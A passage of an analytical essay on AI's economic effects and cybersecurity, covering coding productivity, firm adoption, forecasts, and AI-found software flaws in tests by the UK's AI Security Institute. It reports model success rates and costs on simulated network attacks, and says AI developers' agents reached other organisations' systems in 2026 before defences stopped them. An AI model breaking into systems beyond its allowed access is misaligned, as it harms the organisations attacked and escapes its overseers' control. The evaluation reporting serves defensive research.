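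Even an accurate share of AI-written code would be a poor guide to how much more a company produces. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. The study estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of functions, or small units of a program, in American code in the language Python, and that this raised developers' output by only 3.6 per cent.

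Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. The table above suggests the overstatement could be large. Among GitHub developers who adopted agents working alongside them, lines of code also rose about eightfold, but releases rose by only a fifth. Anthropic's staff may convert code into results more efficiently than the average GitHub user, but line counts don't measure this.

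The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median estimate of 130 research employees in March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues thought it exaggerated, and Anthropic also expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that AI research cannot speed up much until AI does all of it.

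In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, and did none of the work without people. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

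But they measure a share of the work, not its speed. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would get through its work about 35 per cent faster. Claude also helps with most of the rest, which adds to the speedup, but the index does not measure how much.

Anthropic says human code review now holds up its work, as it does at the software company, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested that reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, leaving the rest for people or other tests to find.

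*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A laboratory could therefore be speeding up its research more than outsiders know, or less than it claims.

### How many firms use AI

Most firms are far behind the laboratories. In surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it six months later.

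Earlier figures from this survey are not comparable with current ones. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded tasks like drafting emails. It now asks about use in any business function. Under the old question, about 9 per cent of firms reported using AI in the middle of 2025. Joining the two series would show use almost doubling within months, partly because the question became broader.

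Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). If this continues, the survey will show a steady rise and no sudden jump. But firms can plan only for the AI they know about, so their plans are a poor guide to what they would do with a much better system.

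AI use varies widely by firm size and industry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 per cent did. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

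As with individuals, the number of firms that use AI does not show how much they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that firms will take much longer to reorganise than to buy the tools. It does not contradict the AI Futures Project's argument, which depends on a few powerful adopters.

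### Hidden investment or a small effect

AI may have much to offer even where measured gains are low. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a *productivity J-curve*, in which a new technology seems to reduce productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 contracts a month, then assigns ten people to redesign the work around AI. For a year it produces 90 contracts a month. Statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity, because they count the ten people's labour but not the better methods they are developing. If all 100 people then use the new methods to produce 120 contracts a month, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. Part of that rise is the return on the redesign work, which the statistics did not count as investment.

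American factories went through a long delay of this kind with the electric motor. But a technology with a small effect also produces disappointing figures at first, so supporters of the J-curve can explain away almost any result unless they say what they expect and by when. If they are right, they should be able to point to the hidden investment, such as staff time spent on training and redesign, and firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed little. If both groups still perform about equally after several years, a small effect is the better explanation.

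The software company's experience partly supports this idea. It rebuilt its review process, and its developers took about nine months with the tools to double their output. But their output, measured in pull requests, rose from the start instead of dipping first. The burden showed up instead in reviewers' time and in spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026.

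It is also unclear whether the later gains came from learning. He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but better models came out in the same months. They tried to separate the two effects by looking for a jump after each new model. But they found as large a jump after a made-up release date in August 2025 as after the real ones, so the test could not separate the effect of learning from that of better models.

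Demirer and colleagues think the models are the more likely explanation. They followed programmers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The programmers' gains declined at first, held steady for months, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. If that is typical, firms that adopt late may get most of the benefit at once, without a long period of learning. The J-curve would then be a poor guide to when gains will arrive, at least for work as easy to hand over to AI as coding.

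### Young workers

Firms might also change whom they hire before their output changes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs had fallen relative to that of people the same age in less exposed work. Older workers in the exposed jobs had not seen the same decline. One would expect this if firms were giving AI the routine tasks on which beginners used to start.

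Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. The decline began around the end of 2022, when hardly any firm had reorganised around generative AI. Interest rates were rising steeply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which rules out shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not shocks that fall hardest on junior programmers, who are often the easiest people for a technology company to stop hiring.

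Better evidence would link each firm's hiring to its own use of AI. If hiring of young workers fell mainly at firms that used AI heavily, and only after they adopted it, AI would be the more likely cause. A similar decline at firms that hardly used AI would point to the wider economy, or to managers who had stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

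By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but hospitals wanted more radiologists than ever. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology. Radiologists earned about $520,000 a year on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015, and many posts were vacant.

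Part of the explanation is that the tools were less capable than their test results implied. Many detect only one condition, and some do worse in hospitals whose machines or patients differ from those in the training data, as Epic's sepsis tool did. Hospitals and insurers have also been reluctant to let software issue diagnoses without a doctor's approval.

Hinton's forecast would probably have failed even with better tools, because he judged a whole job by one task. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and teach. If AI made interpretation instant and the other work grew in line with the number of scans, the same staff could handle about 56 per cent more scans. A hospital could employ fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than that.

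Ageing populations need more scans, and doctors tend to order more when results come back quickly, as happened after hospitals replaced film with digital images. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Even for that task, hospitals that year generally still had a radiologist read the scan and sign the report.

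## Whether defenders and rivals are keeping up

Hospitals have had years to decide how far to trust software that reads scans. AI companies have much less time to respond when a competitor releases a better model, as do banks when someone finds a new way to break into their computers. Christiano and Buterin expect rivals and defenders to stay close behind the most capable AI, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check part of that expectation.

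### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI measured how long each new model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

A company can lead for longer than any of its models. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row because o1 replaced its own o1-mini, which had been at the top for 96 days. The median of seven weeks therefore makes competition between companies look somewhat closer than it was. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even within the margin of error, which shortens the measured leads, though a company ahead by so little hardly has a lead.

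Companies further back matter too, especially those that release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and late May 2026. That estimate uses a generous test, which treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

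The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber attacks in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

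The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures what a model can ever do or what it does reliably. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its developer was due to release it openly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

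A 10 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so repeated attempts are cheap. In a real company, though, the first few failures might alert somebody.

### What the gaps say about the future

These figures are good evidence that no company in 2026 had the kind of lead OpenBrain has at the end of *AI 2027*. Several companies could build a model close to the best within months, as Buterin's argument requires. But the figures come from a period when the leaders and followers were improving at broadly similar speeds.

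Suppose two companies both gain 16 points a year on the index, and one is eight points, or six months, behind. The leader then uses its own AI to triple its speed, and the follower does not. Over the next six months the leader gains 24 points and the follower gains eight. The gap has grown from eight points to 24, which would take the follower a year and a half to close even if the leader stopped.

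Cunningham and colleagues doubted that AI was speeding up its own research enough for this to happen yet. If it did begin, the published gaps might not show it in time, because a company could keep its best model for its own research and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results. Keeping the model private could also slow followers, who learn from what the leaders release. But followers might discover the same methods soon afterwards. Everyone would then speed up, and a six-month gap might stay at six months, though the leader could do more in that time than it can today.

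### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The company described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. This programme, *Project Glasswing*, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

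Independent tests support Anthropic's claim that its model was a large advance, though the company had a commercial interest in making it. AISI counted the gains from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. But AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's, because nobody was defending them and an attacker who set off an alarm faced no penalty.

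OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, just over two weeks after Anthropic's Glasswing announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders extra time only until a competitor releases a comparable one, although GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse that an open model would lack.

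### How many flaws, and how many repairs

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on open-source projects, which have code that anyone can read and that much other software depends on. Anthropic's progress report shows how the number of flaws fell as people checked them.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
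| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Only one in ten of the reported flaws that people checked was a false alarm. The model exaggerated severity more often, as 38 per cent of the checked flaws it had rated high or critical turned out to be less serious or not real. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 reports to be confirmed eventually, but this assumes that the unchecked reports are as good as the checked ones, and people had checked only 28 per cent.

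Maintainers had repaired far fewer flaws. According to the web agency Mostly Serious, Anthropic said that they had fully patched less than 1 per cent of the model's findings by the time it published its technical account. A low share was to be expected at the start, since many maintainers had only just received the reports or had yet to receive them. But the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a reason for some secrecy, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but outsiders therefore have to take most of the numbers on trust.

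Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but the formal security advisory for the release had only 41 entries. An entry can cover many bugs, and Mozilla has long grouped memory errors found during its own testing under a few shared entries, so the gap doesn't prove that Mozilla invented the other 230 fixes. The 271 flaws were not necessarily 271 separate ways for attackers to take over a computer, because developers often fix a suspicious bug without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Comparing 271 with the number of entries in an older advisory would greatly exaggerate how much difference AI had made.

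Firefox is also unusually easy to repair, because Mozilla's staff write the browser, decide when to release a new version and send it automatically to most users. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library can't do any of this for the thousands of products that contain it.

### Why repairs take longer

An AI can search many programs for flaws at once, and with more computing power it can search more. Repairing a flaw takes more steps, and different people control them. Somebody must confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it. Every organisation that uses the program then has to learn about the fix, test it with its own systems and install it, which may have to wait until a machine can be switched off. AI can help with several of these steps, but hospital staff, for example, must still approve restarting their scanners.

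Defence depends on how quickly fixes spread, because a fix protects people only once they install it. Delay is more dangerous with software than it was with electric motors in factories, because attackers can use a published fix to find the weakness in the old version.

Defenders were already struggling to keep up before Mythos Preview. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, during the year, organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in firewalls and other devices that connect company networks to the internet. The median repair took 32 days. Meanwhile, the security company Mandiant estimated that the average time attackers took to exploit a newly published flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Models of the time were much less capable, so AI is unlikely to explain most of that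 fall.

Some equipment cannot be repaired in a month, or at all. Energy companies still run old machines not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which covers the latest annual review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency's own summary, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find. A power company may have to replace an old machine like this, which can take years and cost far more than a software update.

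### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of the research centre CSET uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The first system with a new ability is usually expensive, and only a few companies can build it. The cost then falls, other developers catch up, and eventually almost anybody can have it. Toner argues that trying to stop this spread would require ever more intrusive controls as the cost fell. She would rather use the buffer to prepare, for instance by repairing software or screening orders for dangerous DNA.

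Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience to nonproliferation, but Toner's argument depends only on some delay before other developers catch up with the first, not on AI's effects taking decades. AISI likewise describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare.

If open models follow the best closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a model like Mythos Preview should have become available to everyone between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate cannot predict this, because it is based on models released before the big jump in April. Kimi K3's single success in July fits the early end of the range, but its nine failures suggest a later date for an equally reliable model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any of the tasks in one set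 of simulated attacks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer.

Whether five months is long enough depends on who has to adapt. In that time, a browser company can search all its code and send out the repairs. An average organisation in Verizon's data would have time to install a fix that already existed, but almost half of the flaws in that data were still not fully repaired at the end of the year. Five months is too short to replace the control systems of a power station. An estimate of harm that assigns every defender the average repair time will therefore miss the defenders that attackers are most likely to reach.

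The buffer also helps only if defenders know about it. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do and shared it with companies whose repairs would protect many other people. If a criminal group or a hostile government had developed such a model first, it would have had good reason to keep it secret, and defenders would have started preparing only when they noticed the first attacks.

### When both sides search harder

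Even if everyone eventually has the same tools, attackers may benefit from them before defenders do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides increase their investment together, in some conflicts this favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

For example, if two countries have a few hundred soldiers each, the defender cannot watch the whole border and the attacker can walk through a gap. If both have millions, the defender can fill every gap. Software may follow the same pattern, with flaws in place of gaps.

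Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders have not repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 500 |

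In the middle column, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws. After that they help defenders, and with perfect tools attackers have no usable flaws left. In the right-hand column, better tools always help attackers. If p is the share of flaws each side finds and q is the share of their finds that defenders repair in time, attackers can use 1,000 × p(1 − qp) flaws. This number is largest when p is 1/(2q), so if q is a half or less, it keeps rising until p = 1.

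Buterin's optimism about software therefore depends as much on repairing flaws as on finding them. His case is strong for programs like Firefox, where q is probably close to one, and weak for old equipment that nobody updates. Once the tools are good, an organisation that already knows about far more flaws than it repairs gains little from another search and would probably benefit more from extra repairs.

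The table leaves out three things that could change the result. First, two sides with the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so whoever searches first gains more than the table implies. This supports giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing did. Second, developers keep writing code with new flaws. If AI helps them write more than they can check, as at the software company that tried to double its output, the supply of flaws may never run out. Third, attackers do not need a flaw if an employee gives them a password. According to ITPro, 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts.

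### The record by the end of 2026

A surge in successful attacks would be the clearest sign that defenders were losing, but the British figures up to August 2026 do not show one. In the preceding twelve months the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks. Of these, 337 needed its help, down from 429 the year before, and 80 were "nationally significant", down from 204. The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it depends on what victims report and how officials classify it. Less than five of the twelve months came after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and attackers had no open model of similar strength for most of that time. The figures therefore mainly cover the buffer and are weak evidence of what follows it.

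The models had meanwhile improved. AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Eight months earlier, AISI had been testing Mythos Preview on what it described as a small, weakly defended network.

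Nobody was guarding the network, which makes the result less alarming. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

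Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. By then defenders will have had two partly overlapping buffers, one for Mythos Preview and one for Astra, and an organisation still installing repairs from the first will already be behind when the second begins. He advises organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect whatever does not need the internet, and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new. The median repair time in Verizon's data is 32 days, which shows how far many organisations are from repairing flaws within hours.

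Defenders have also had some practice against AI outside the laboratory, because in 2026 AI developers' own agents reached other organisations' systems before defences stopped them. One target, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees this as a sign that open models can protect many others. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, thinks Delangue is overstating the case, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can. Hugging Face has its own AI engineers, so its experience shows much more about what a technology company can do than about how a hospital would have coped.

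## What forecasters expect, and where they have been wrong

Most forecasts of AI's effects concern 2030 or later, and records of adoption and cyber attacks cover only the last few years, so it is too early to check those forecasts. But we can examine how forecasters infer AI's effects from its capabilities. The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or did research on AI policy, and the superforecasters had been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

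### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents first judged the chances of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, which regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay.

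Respondents then forecast the American economy, once taking everything into account and once for each scenario. The table gives average probabilities and median forecasts. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
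|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For 2025 to 2029, the economists' overall forecast was also 2.5 per cent a year, close to the recent rate of 2.4. They forecast growth of 2.0 per cent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid, and gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.5. The overall forecast stays near the trend because the economists think the rapid scenario is unlikely and expect it to raise growth by only about a percentage point.

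These forecasts predict more change than they seem to. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth in the late 2020s at only 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. Growth of 3.5 per cent would be about as fast as in the 1990s boom, and by 2050 the economy would be 25 per cent larger in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast.

AI is not the only cause of the expected fall in participation. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected participation to drop seven points from its February 2026 level of 62 per cent. In the slow scenario, they still expected a drop of 2.8 points, mainly because the population is ageing. The difference of 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, is a rough estimate of the further drop that faster AI progress would cause.

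Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10 per cent a year in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario came true. The economists expected lower growth but were far from certain. Their typical range for the same years, meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure, was 1 to 7 per cent.

The sample is small. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and some of those did not meet the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who accept an eight-hour survey and people who don't.

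### What economists disagree about

Forecasts of growth can differ because forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy. Karger and colleagues separated the two with a *variance decomposition*, which divides the total spread of the forecasts by cause.

The researchers fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high growth forecasts, giving a probability to every possible growth rate. They did this for both the overall forecast and the forecast under the rapid scenario. From these two curves and the probability the economist gave the rapid scenario, they worked out what the economist must expect if that scenario doesn't happen, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one. They then pooled all the economists' curves.

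The parts are easier to understand if we imagine drawing growth rates from this pool repeatedly, each time picking a scenario, then an economist, and then a value from that economist's curve. The draws will differ for four reasons.

| Reason the draws differ | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists expect different things within the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
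| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The first and third rows measure uncertainty, which would exist even if all economists agreed, and the second and fourth measure disagreement. For growth, the economists' disagreement about what AI of a given capability would do is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about how capable AI will be. The AI experts show the same pattern.

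The economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The fourth row is still tiny because it equals d² times the variance of the probabilities that economists gave the rapid scenario, where d is the gap between average growth in that scenario and average growth otherwise. The published results imply that d is only about one percentage point, so economists can disagree widely about the chances of rapid AI progress and still make similar growth forecasts.

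In an invented example from the paper, one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40 per cent probability and expects 8 per cent growth if it happens, while another gives it 10 per cent and expects 6 per cent growth. Both expect growth of about 2 per cent otherwise. The fourth row then comes to 11 per cent of the total and the second to only 3, so these two disagree mainly about AI. The finding that experts differ mostly over economic effects is therefore sound for the people surveyed, but it might not hold in a group whose members expect AI to transform the economy if it arrives.

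Some disagreement about AI may also have ended up in the second row. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could picture different abilities when considering the rapid scenario, since it combines research, programming and robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar but small effect. Disagreement within the rapid scenario alone makes up 5.6 per cent of the spread in growth forecasts for the late 2020s, still far more than 0.3 per cent.

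The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem. The scenarios stop at 2030, so respondents had to imagine the next twenty years of AI progress. An economist who expects AI to level off after 2030 and one who expects it to keep improving would give different forecasts for the same scenario, and the method would count this as disagreement about the economy. That may be one reason the second row is so much larger for participation in 2050, and AI experts expected faster growth than economists.

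### Forecasts that leave AI as it is

Tom Cunningham (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which compares published forecasts. He thought the forecasters disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become, and much less about how quickly people would adopt it or how easily it could replace human work. In his reading, many economists who forecast small effects are effectively assuming no further AI progress.

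AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade. Some of the lower estimates start from a list of tasks that existing AI can help with. For example, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, using other researchers' judgements of which tasks GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it. At the higher end, Anton Korinek modelled an economy in which AI can do nearly everything people do, and found that productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year.

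These two estimates are compatible because they are about different machines. The lower one is misleading only if someone reports it as a forecast for the 2030s, which would mean assuming that workplaces adapt while the technology stays the same.

Cunningham's findings and those of Karger and colleagues can both be right, because they compared different kinds of forecast. Published forecasts use different assumptions about AI, and their results may differ mostly for that reason. The survey gave everyone the same three scenarios, which removed much of that difference and revealed disagreement that had other causes. Most economists in the survey did not predict explosive growth even when they assumed rapid AI progress, which might surprise a forecaster who has read only the published range.

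### Why the rapid scenario changes so little

People who expect AI to transform the world would find 3.5 per cent a remarkably low forecast for an economy in which machines have been able to do most tasks as cheaply as people for about fifteen years. The economists may have based it on what they know about bottlenecks and adoption, or they may have pictured today's economy with better software, which would be the fixed-background assumption again.

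The written explanations give some support to the first interpretation. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of chips and power, the time it takes to build data centres, trade wars and an ageing population. Some expected disasters in the rapid scenario, such as war or social unrest, which would lower growth for different reasons. But the instructions had already listed regulation, social norms and integration as possible obstacles, so it is not surprising that respondents wrote about such obstacles.

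Slow adoption explains the forecast for 2030 much better than the one for 2050. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of working hours assisted by generative AI to rise from about 3 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. If people use AI in most of their working hours and growth is still 3.5 per cent, something other than slow adoption must be holding growth down. Weak links could do so, as in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's projections. But the economists would then need to believe that some important tasks will remain hard to automate long after AI has surpassed people at most of them.

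Other answers fit the second interpretation better. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected business and analytical jobs to employ about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, the same share as in 2025. The assumption of rapid progress also made no statistically detectable difference to how economists ranked occupations by expected change in employment by 2030. Their rankings were unrelated to a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. The ranking evidence is weak, because each person ranked only ten of 43 occupation groups and five years is a short time for firms to reorganise. Still, one might expect an economist who had thought through the rapid scenario to move clerks and paralegals down the list.

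In the rapid scenario, however, the economists did expect society to change a good deal, even if its growth rate looked familiar. They expected skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from 13 to 8 per cent of the labour force by 2050, and care and service work to grow from 46 to 57 per cent. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, up from 71.

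The survey's design may have kept the growth forecasts close to past growth rates. Respondents saw charts of historical data as they answered, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this could have made them rely too heavily on that data. Superforecasters cited historical growth more often than any other reason for their forecasts. Some respondents also departed from the scenario, usually by assuming that AI would improve faster at mental work and robots more slowly. Those who assumed this were forecasting for a milder scenario, in which physical work was a bottleneck.

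The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the reasoning of the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. They tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle, and some wondered whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world. Some sceptical economists argued that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. That is true, but no developed economy has had machines that could do most of its research either, so the precedent is not conclusive evidence of what would happen if one did.

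Bottlenecks and slow adoption therefore explain the forecasts for the late 2020s well, because most of those years would pass before the rapid scenario was complete. For 2050, the survey results do not show whether the forecasts reflect well-informed caution or a failure of imagination. To help distinguish the two, the researchers could hide the historical charts from a randomly chosen half of the respondents, which would show how much the charts affect the forecasts. They could also ask each economist to name the tasks that would still need people in 2050 and estimate how much of the economy those tasks would make up. An economist with a specific bottleneck in mind could answer, and others could then check whether the growth forecast followed from that answer.

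### Forecasts of capability and their results

Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to check, because the results arrive within months. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The median expert on the panel predicted that AI would score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions. A model has already scored 33 per cent on an earlier set of problems.

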